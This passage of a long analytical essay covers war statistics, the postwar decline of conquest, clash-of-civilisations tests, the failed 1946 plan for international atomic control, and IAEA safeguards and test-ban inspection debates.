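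Clauset, a computer scientist, studied 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars looked random. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes of wars fitted a power law, in which the chance of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and he estimated α at 1.53. The chance of a war with more than x deaths is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so it falls only by a factor of about 3.4 when x increases tenfold.

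Under such a rule, a long run of small wars can end with one that kills more people than all the others combined. Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated history many times on the assumption that nothing had changed. He kept the date of each war but drew its size at random from the full list. In 62% of the simulations, there was a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A peace like the one after 1945 is therefore ordinary even if the underlying danger is constant. If the post-war rate continued, it would take about another hundred years to show at conventional levels of confidence that something had changed. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar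 Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100–140 years and said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might need less time.

His test is demanding because it counts a quiet period anywhere in the two centuries. Someone with a prior reason to expect a change around 1940 could test only the years since then. If 24 large wars fell at random over the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That suggests a change but isn't strong evidence of one, and it is weaker evidence if 1940 was chosen because large wars became rarer then.

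Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the whole range of battle deaths rather than just the largest wars, and identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found several changes, including one before the World Wars and one after them. These findings are compatible with Clauset's claim, which is only that any change cannot have been dramatic.

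Part of the wider disagreement is about whether to count war deaths in absolute numbers or per head. World population has grown so much since 1823 that almost any method shows deaths per head falling. Clauset uses absolute numbers because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. His approach suits the study of what causes wars, but someone estimating their own chance of dying in one has good reason to prefer the rate per head.

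### Nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and American power

Several things besides law could explain the improvement, however large it was. Nuclear weapons may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war. But they cannot explain why conquest declined before 1945, and they have less to do with why two small countries without powerful allies leave each other's borders alone.

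Trade fits the historical timing better. Mulder observes that conquest fell when the world economy was becoming more integrated and returned when trade collapsed in the 1930s. But trade was also flourishing before the First World War. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier statistical study of lesser military disputes, using wars instead, and found no effect of trade. Since wars are rare, the method could easily miss a modest effect.

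Democracies have seldom if ever fought full-scale wars against each other, depending on how one defines "democracy" and "full-scale war". For most of the post-war period, however, most states were not democracies, and those states rarely conquered each other either.

American power is harder to separate from law. Iraq and Indonesia broke the same rule by invading a neighbour, but a great power wanted to enforce it only against Iraq. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council authorised force, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. When Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the Council called on it to withdraw, but Indonesia was an American partner and stayed for 24 years.

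The law still had some effect in East Timor. The UN never recognised the annexation, which kept the territory's status open until 1999, when Indonesia agreed to a vote and the people chose independence. Non-recognition makes stolen land less valuable because other governments can refuse to accept its passports, exports or fishing rights. But it works slowly, and a conqueror who cares more about prestige or security than trade may put up with it.

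Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rival explanations assume the idea behind the Pact. They argue that states use nuclear weapons to deter aggression rather than to conquer, and prefer trade to annexation, because they know conquests will not "stick". This is plausible for trade, but a government that fears annihilation has a reason not to attack its enemy whether or not a treaty forbids it.

### When permanent members use force

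Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution that eleven of the fifteen members supported. On 2 March the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to five. Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under a clause in the Genocide Convention, which both countries had joined. In March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia ignored the order.

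The International Criminal Court, a separate court that tries individuals, issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023, but Curran explains that its statute prevented it from charging him with aggression. She adds that Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia promised in the 1990s to respect Ukraine's borders.

By 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, some 45,000 square miles including Crimea. On Hathaway and Shapiro's figures, that equals nearly eight years of conquest worldwide at the post-war average rate, but less than five months at the rate before 1928. The law permitted other countries to arm Ukraine and gave them a common reason to impose sanctions and refuse to recognise the annexations, though it did not stop the invasion. Beyond that support, it was mainly Ukraine's army that kept Russia from taking more land.

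The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authority from the Security Council. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts the American occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan as violent "state deaths", though the United States wanted to replace the governments rather than annex the land. Figures on conquest therefore leave out some of the most serious breaches of the Charter.

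In January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela. An essay on the blog The Greek Courier (2026) cites local authorities who reported at least 80 deaths, and argues that self-defence could not justify the operation because drug trafficking is not an armed attack. Under Kellogg's version of self-defence, the United States would have decided for itself whether the operation qualified. The Charter's version is stricter, but the United States can veto any enforcement of it.

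The Pact's defenders are worried. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, describe President Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims as a challenge to the principle they had credited with so much. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, ask whether the post-war legal order is dissolving. If one government's change of policy can do this much damage, the rule depended heavily on that government's support, which is close to what the critics of the 1940s said about any law without a police force.

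### Do civilisations clash?

Northrop and Bozeman argued that deep cultural differences stood in the way of a common law. In the 1990s Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, made the related prediction that the main conflicts after the Cold War would occur between civilisations. He divided the world into about eight, including Western, Islamic, Orthodox and Sinic (Chinese).

Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox tested the idea in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?* (2000). They recorded which pairs of states had militarised disputes between 1950 and 1992, meaning disputes in which a government threatened, displayed or used force. They then compared pairs that shared a civilisation with pairs that did not, controlling for factors such as distance, alliances, relative power, trade and democracy.

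The controls matter because neighbours fight more often than distant states and are more likely to share a culture. In an invented world with 100 pairs of neighbouring states and 1,000 distant pairs, suppose 4% of neighbouring pairs and 0.1% of distant pairs have a dispute each year, whatever their cultures. If 80 of the neighbouring pairs and 100 of the distant ones share a culture, about 1.8% of all same-culture pairs have a dispute each year, compared with 0.2% of the others. Sharing a culture would appear to make disputes more likely even though it had no effect.

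With these controls, Russett and his co-authors found that states from different civilisations were no more likely to have disputes than other states. Western states were less likely to have disputes with each other, but this was not true of states within the other civilisations. Disputes between civilisations became less common as the Cold War ended.

In *Clear and Present Strangers* (2001), Errol Henderson and Richard Tucker studied wars rather than disputes, over a longer period. They found that from 1816 to 1945, states of the same civilisation were more likely to fight each other than states of different civilisations. They found no significant link between civilisation and war during the Cold War or from 1989 to 1992.

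Huntington answered Russett and his co-authors that his theory was about the world after the Cold War, and their data covered only four years of that period. His complaint was fair, because four years is too short for a study of wars. In 2002 Giacomo Chiozza extended the record of disputes to 1997 and still found no support for Huntington's thesis. None of these tests covers conflicts within states, where religious and ethnic differences may matter more. The tests also don't show whether different cultures could agree on a common law, because they measure only fighting, and two states can live in peace without being able to agree on one.

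### Joining a treaty and keeping it

Treaties test more directly whether different cultures can accept the same rules. By the end of 2024, the treaties protecting the ozone layer had 198 parties, the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims had 196, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had 196 parties, including every member of the UN except the United States. If unfamiliarity with Western law kept countries out of treaties, non-Western countries would have been more likely than the United States to stay out.

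Signing a treaty is easy, however. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Hathaway herself studied 166 countries over nearly forty years. She found that violations were common, and that countries that had ratified a treaty sometimes had worse records than otherwise expected. She suggested that governments could ratify treaties to relieve outside pressure without changing their behaviour. The political scientist Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that ratification helped most in countries partway between dictatorship and stable democracy, where citizens had both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of winning in court.

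The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, which most human rights treaties lack. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later held its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack. The attack was possible because Syrian officials had kept or made a weapon that inspectors had not found, not because they misunderstood a Western concept. Sohn had raised the same problem about hidden atomic bombs.

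In *International Law and the Mediation of Culture* (2014), the international relations scholar Christian Reus-Smit argues that law is itself an institution through which people of different cultures negotiate. It settles who may take part, which forum they use, and what status the result will have. He criticises both those who ignore culture and those who treat it as the foundation on which law must rest.

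Reus-Smit's example is the pair of human rights covenants that the General Assembly adopted in 1966. States disagreed deeply about rights, but they argued as formal equals within procedures they all recognised, and the texts they produced have been cited in later disputes. Northrop had expected living law to come first and an effective treaty to follow, but in Reus-Smit's account a treaty can help create the common ground, though it does not guarantee much of it. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic and social rights.

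### National versions of a universal law

Lawyers who use the same treaties may still learn different versions of international law. In *Is International Law International?* (2017), the Australian lawyer Anthea Roberts compared elite law faculties and textbooks, mainly in the five permanent members of the Security Council. She concluded that international lawyers form a "divisible college" of separate but overlapping national communities, and that Western materials and people have far more influence than others.

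In his review, *E Pluribus Unum? (A Divisible College?)*, Gleider Hernández finds much of the evidence compelling but questions Roberts's focus on the five veto powers, which he says may reproduce the imbalance she describes. He also notes that she had to rely on networks of students for material in languages she did not read. He argues that the lawyers still share a sense of which ideas count as legal arguments.

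Differences in training may not produce different law. In *On Is International Law International?*, Stephan accepts that the national differences are systematic but says Roberts does not connect them to particular legal claims. He notes that Russian lawyers mostly study and publish at home, while Chinese lawyers often do both abroad. If education determined their views, the two groups should disagree on many issues. Yet their governments have issued joint principles that stress state sovereignty, while their specialists differ on trade and investment. Shared interests could explain this pattern at least as well as culture.

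Older evidence counts against the claim that only the West developed rules above rulers. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, by the Sri Lankan judge Christopher Weeramantry, surveys limits on warfare in many traditions. In the *Ramayana*, an Indian epic, Prince Rama forbids his half-brother to use a weapon that would destroy the enemy's whole race, saying that the ancient laws of war prohibit it even though the enemy's cause is unjust. The Laws of Manu banned poisoned and barbed arrows, Islamic law protected monks, women and children, and a Church council condemned the crossbow in 1139.

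Weeramantry's examples make it hard to argue that impersonal limits on war are peculiar to the West. They are weaker evidence of how people fought. European armies kept using crossbows, and a crossbow bolt killed King Richard I of England in 1199. Weeramantry quotes a verse of Deuteronomy that protects fruit trees during a siege, but a few verses earlier the Israelites are commanded to leave nothing alive in certain cities. People can use a tradition that old and varied to support restraint or slaughter, depending on which parts they choose to follow.

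### The war that is not in the data

We can learn a fair amount about ordinary wars between states from these studies, because there have been about a hundred such wars since 1816, enough to compare periods and types of country. But the kind of war that worried Einstein and Russell has never happened.

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since 1945. If the yearly risk had been constant at 3.6%, the chance of getting through the 81 years without one would still have been about 5%. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk below 3.6% with much confidence.

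Extrapolating from smaller wars does not solve the problem. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or roughly 0.6% a year. Extended further, the same curve gives about a 2% chance per century of a war with more battle deaths than there are people alive. The curve fits past wars well, but it does not account for missiles, warning systems or the size of arsenals.

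A change that makes war less frequent can also make the worst war more destructive. In one hypothetical world, a war that kills ten million people breaks out every fifty years on average, which amounts to 200,000 deaths a year. In another, a war that would kill a billion people has a 0.1% chance of starting each year, which amounts to an average of a million deaths a year, five times as many. Yet the second world has a 92% chance of going eighty years without such a war, and its historians would then describe those years as a long peace.

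## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan for international control. An international body would own or manage the parts of the atomic industry that could produce a bomb. The plan was much more limited than the world federation that Einstein and Reves wanted, since nations would keep their armies and most of their sovereignty. But it came from a government that had the bomb, and the Soviet Union responded with its own plan. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

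### From Bohr to the United Nations

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control more than a year before Hiroshima. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Bohr did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to the factories and bombs.

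Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt came to see him mainly as a possible security risk. Churchill thought Bohr had come "very near the edge of mortal crimes" by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Soviet spies were already passing on information about the project, so Western silence kept less from Stalin than Churchill supposed. It also gave Stalin a reason to distrust his allies.

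American officials came to support international control slowly. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, proposed reaching it in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors and exchange information about ore and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of this plan after finding that having the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. In Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

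### An authority that owns the dangerous work

Byrnes then needed a detailed American proposal. A committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, appointed five consultants, who worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others, three of them company executives, about atomic energy.

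Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began with the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. They unanimously rejected it as a sufficient safeguard. (Their work is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.)

Part of the problem was technical. Making fuel for power and making bombs involve mostly the same work. If nations were allowed to own the plants, an inspector who found one would learn little, because the offence would depend on what the owner intended to do with the product. Inspectors would therefore have to watch everything, and an agency that did no research of its own might not recognise a new type of bomb factory.

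The consultants considered the political and human problems more serious. They cited an estimate that a single plant separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check accounts, instruments and people of every rank. The inspectors would also need to know where scientists worked, and probably where students did. The consultants expected Americans to dislike such scrutiny as much as anyone, and thought few able people would take such a dreary job. They saw rivalry between nations as the main difficulty. As long as governments ran their own dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too.

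Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and refine the ore. It would also own and run the reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. They thought this feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. Thorium can yield bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. Nations and companies could do nearly everything else, including medical research and certain kinds of power generation, some of it under licence.

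This makes a violation much easier to recognise. Suppose geologists find a government mining uranium. Under a ban with inspection, the government can say the ore is for a power station, and years may pass before anyone can prove otherwise. Under the Authority, nobody else may mine uranium for any purpose, so the mine itself is a violation and other countries can respond at once.

A government might also seize the Authority's plants. The consultants did not expect a token UN guard to prevent this, so they proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a strategic balance. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could then seize theirs.

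The plan therefore kept a mild form of deterrence, much like the one Schelling later wanted for a disarmed world. In the earlier example of countries X and Y, Y gained its advantage because X discovered Y's rearmament ten days late. If Y had to expel an international staff before it could begin rearming, X would know the same day. But Y would start with working plants and perhaps a stockpile, so it might need far less than 90 days to make a bomb. The consultants wanted the Authority to keep its stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

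### Weak points in the report

The consultants hoped to make such stocks safe by "denaturing" them. This meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope, a different form of the same element, that would make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in power stations. Nations could then run their own power reactors on denatured fuel. A nation that diverted the fuel from a reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort.

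Other scientists criticised denaturing soon after the government published the report on 28 March. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, called leading project scientists together to assess how much safety it gave, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. Most power stations now run on uranium too dilute to explode, so Zaidi and Dafoe's description of denaturing as technically impossible is too sweeping for uranium, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to denature plutonium. Without one, the Authority would have had to run many more of the world's reactors itself or go back to relying on inspectors. The consultants already expected the Authority's plants to supply about half of all atomic power.

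They also thought that nobody could release energy by fusing light atoms in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. The mistake did limited damage to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, and control of uranium would still have prevented both.

Secret factories were a harder problem. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected one, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. A government that had hidden a bomb factory would presumably refuse. The Authority would learn something useful from the refusal, but it would need the great powers to act on it.

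### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan, and gave him the power to rewrite it. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He addressed the UN commission on 14 June, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. The last two columns of the table below follow Zaidi and Dafoe's summaries.

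| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns or leases uranium mines and owns all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, but private companies mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Mainly a search for unauthorised mines, with lighter checks on licensed work | A survey of raw materials first, then licences and inspection | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
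| Sanctions | No fixed penalty; other countries can take over the plants on their own soil | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Veto | Left to later negotiation | None on atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |
| Order of steps | Control of raw materials first; negotiators decide when the United States stops making bombs | Soviet resources surveyed early; American bombs go last | All states destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

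Each government's plan was safest for the government that proposed it. If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after the survey, the Americans would have known where the Soviet Union's uranium was and would still have had their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its uranium and about its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

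This advantage predated Baruch's proposal. Barnard and colleagues had assured their readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point in the transition. Acheson's committee added that the country would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority was set up. These published assurances made the plan easier to defend in Washington, but Soviet diplomats could read them too.

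The Gromyko Plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to scrap its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union had none. The immediate loss would have been small, since the Americans had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and knew how to make more. But the plan did not control raw materials or research, so the United States would have had little assurance that Stalin's programme had stopped. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government proposed the plan for propaganda and did not expect anyone to accept it.

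By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly to make sure that the Soviet Union took the blame for failure. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. On 30 December the UN commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood that the abstentions amounted to a veto, because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan, and no scheme could work unless it covered Soviet uranium.

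### Why neither government gave way

Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not much fear an arms race, and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

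Those two remarks point to different explanations. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, no concession could have changed his mind. But if he wanted it because he expected them to keep theirs, an early and visible American sacrifice might have changed it. Truman never offered one, so historians can't tell from the record which explanation is right. They have also written much less about the Soviet side of the negotiations than about the American side.

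Inspection would have caused trouble even under a milder Soviet leader. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb factories, the Americans needed to know what was in its industrial regions. American war planners wanted the same information, because they knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets. Inspection would have been much less dangerous to the Soviet Union once the American bombs were gone, but the Americans would not give up their bombs until they had inspected.

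The American monopoly made matters worse, because officials expected it to last. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. He relied partly on an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, which he kept secret, so few people could challenge his reasoning. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and they were nearly right.

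A politician's view of the plan depended heavily on how long he believed the American atomic monopoly would last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of information might shorten a rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. A politician who expected the monopoly to end soon anyway could see that as a small loss, but one who expected it to last 20 years would think almost any agreement foolish.

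The American armed forces also wanted atomic bombs to offset the Soviet army, which was much stronger than the Western forces in Europe. International control would have removed the American advantage and left the Soviet one in place. Abolishing a single weapon generally raises this problem. A federation that controlled all major weapons would have avoided it, but would have been even harder to negotiate.

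The quarrel over the veto took up much of the summer but probably decided little. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would either fight it or not, whatever the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the public that abolishing the veto was essential, and he could not easily back down. His critics were right that the veto mattered little for punishing a great power, but this was less obviously true of the veto Gromyko wanted, which covered all atomic matters. If it had let one government block an investigation, the others might have lost the early warning on which any such treaty depended.

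Espionage and secrecy both hurt the plan. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic information in North America. Public support for international control fell, and Truman, who had favoured civilian control of atomic energy at home, gave in to demands for a stronger military role. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union.

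Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing how few bombs the country had. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, about 28 times as many as the country had at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the actual number in 1947. Without knowing the size of its arsenal, the government could not easily judge what it would lose by giving it up.

Domestic politics affected the plan most through the choice of Baruch. Truman appointed him largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Scientists might have examined the plan more critically, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over a separate bill to regulate atomic energy at home. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

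These domestic pressures help explain why the American offer became harsher between March and June, but not why the plan failed. Stalin would still have opposed a gentler offer, and the problem of inspection would have remained.

### Was it a conflict of cultures?

Northrop thought that a common law needs support in the living law of each people it binds. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, briefly acted on a similar belief. In December 1944, and again in July 1945, he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government before the United States shared atomic information. By September he had concluded that the Soviet government would never agree and that the bomb was too dangerous for the United States to wait. He then proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviets would not build a bomb and the West would not use one.

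Northrop's theory best fits the dispute over property. The Authority would have owned mines and factories in the Soviet Union, where the government claimed to own all industry on behalf of the workers. In Korovin's terms, this rule had "social content", unlike a postal treaty. But neither government much liked international ownership. It also conflicted with some American beliefs, and Baruch's version returned mining and refining to private companies.

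Soviet distrust of the Authority is a weaker example. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. He could reach that conclusion by counting votes in the United Nations, without any theory of capitalism. A later Soviet government accepted American inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, so the earlier refusal to admit inspectors was not a permanent feature of Russian culture either.

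The United States and Britain could not agree to share the bomb either, although they had a common language and legal tradition and British scientists had worked on it. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to go on cooperating, but Truman ignored the agreement, Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb. The Soviet-American failure can therefore be explained without a difference of civilisation.

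Ideology did affect how much each side feared the other. American planners did not list British cities as targets, and British leaders did not feel threatened by the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Distrust between communists and capitalists made the same bombs more frightening and every concession riskier. But this is a different problem from the one Northrop described. American and Soviet leaders understood well enough what the proposed rules required, and each suspected the other would use them to gain an advantage.

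### How much can one failure teach?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI. They conclude that a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a new weapon is frightening enough and a recent war has discredited ordinary politics. But the proposal's supporters may be unreliable. Baruch and his advisers favoured international control only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States, and they preferred no agreement to a compromise. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer had given up and asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

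They also find that technical experts can strongly influence a plan but may lose control of it once politicians take over. Attempts at cooperation can also do harm by revealing secrets, offending allies and raising public hopes that the negotiators then disappoint.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the plan's failure is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to study how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, and not to infer too much from the outcome. They add that no historical episode of this kind offers "a clean analogy" for AI.

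This caution is consistent with their judgement that the failure was "overdetermined" only if the shock is large enough to remove several causes at once. An overdetermined failure has more than enough causes, so removing any one of them should have made no difference. Their own examples are shocks of this larger kind. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, or leaders on both sides might have worried far more about a long arms race.

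The most useful counterfactual is a world in which the United States and the Soviet Union had equal atomic and conventional forces. Even without kinder or wiser leaders, they could have given up the same weapons at the same time, so neither would have had to go first. But in 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to give up in exchange.

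## What has restrained nuclear weapons without a world government?

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments made narrower agreements on power stations, test explosions, the number of countries with bombs and the number of missiles, but never created a single authority over atomic weapons. The largest powers stayed sovereign and armed. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose to about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to just over 12,000. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

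### Inspectors instead of owners

President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that countries share atomic technology for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The agency roughly follows the scheme that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had rejected as inadequate in 1946, in which nations own their reactors and fuel plants, promise not to make bombs with them, and let inspectors check that they comply.

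The agency calls these checks safeguards, and they are mainly a form of bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records how much plutonium and uranium it holds and everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors test the records against their own measurements. For any period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 940 kg. The books show 60 kg left. If inspectors find 57 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may have stuck to the pipes, someone may have misread a scale, or someone may have taken it.

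The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built the necessary factories and tested the other components.

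| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors need to visit. A monthly visit might catch a theft of used fuel before anyone could make a bomb from it, but would probably be too late for plutonium metal. Inspectors look for a single large theft and for small ones that add up to a significant quantity. They also have to watch for tricks, such as replacing real fuel rods with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

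Bookkeeping works well at a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel rods, but less well at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Closing the books every month would cut the error to about 7 kg per month. But a thief who took half a kilogram a week would have 26 kg after a year, and no single month's books would clearly show it. The agency therefore also uses cameras and tamper-proof seals.

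The IAEA's significant quantities are a compromise. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, experts recommended numerical goals for detection in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the IAEA has used them in its planning ever since. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) warns against reading the significant quantities as the least material that will make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget would not easily allow.

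A larger weakness is that bookkeeping covers only the material a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme while the IAEA checked its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. About 140 states have accepted it. Carl Robichaud, who told this history in the magazine Asterisk, thinks a careful and patient cheat would probably still succeed.

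The agency also has little authority over countries that already have bombs. It checks only particular facilities and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France choose which facilities to offer for inspection and may withdraw material from them. Safeguards can make it hard for a country to divert its power programme to bombs, but they do not reduce an existing arsenal.

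### Three inspections or seven?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. The following June their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspections, so neither side had much reason to refuse it.

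A ban on nuclear tests was harder. The two countries and Britain had been discussing one since 1958, partly because fallout frightened the public and partly because new types of warhead are hard to develop without testing. Countries could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the tester's territory. But a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the surest way to tell the two apart was to visit the site.

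Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, down from as many as 20 in earlier talks. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had told the Soviet negotiators that about three would be enough, and he complained to an American visitor that he had been made to look foolish in front of his colleagues.

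A calculation with invented figures illustrates the two governments' dispute. Suppose seismographs record 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year. Inspectors visit the sites of some of these tremors, chosen at random, and always recognise a test site. The table gives their chance of catching at least one secret test in a year.

| Secret tests that year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
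|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% | 40% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% | 93% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% | over 99% |

A single test would probably escape detection with either three or seven inspections. But a country that needed five tests a year for three years would run a 62% risk of exposure with three inspections and a 91% risk with seven. No seismologist could say which of these figures was good enough. Daley makes the same point about the real negotiations, in which each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

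The Soviet government also regarded inspectors as potential spies, with some reason. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose weaknesses in the other. For example, inspectors visiting the site of a suspicious tremor in Siberia might discover a missile base.

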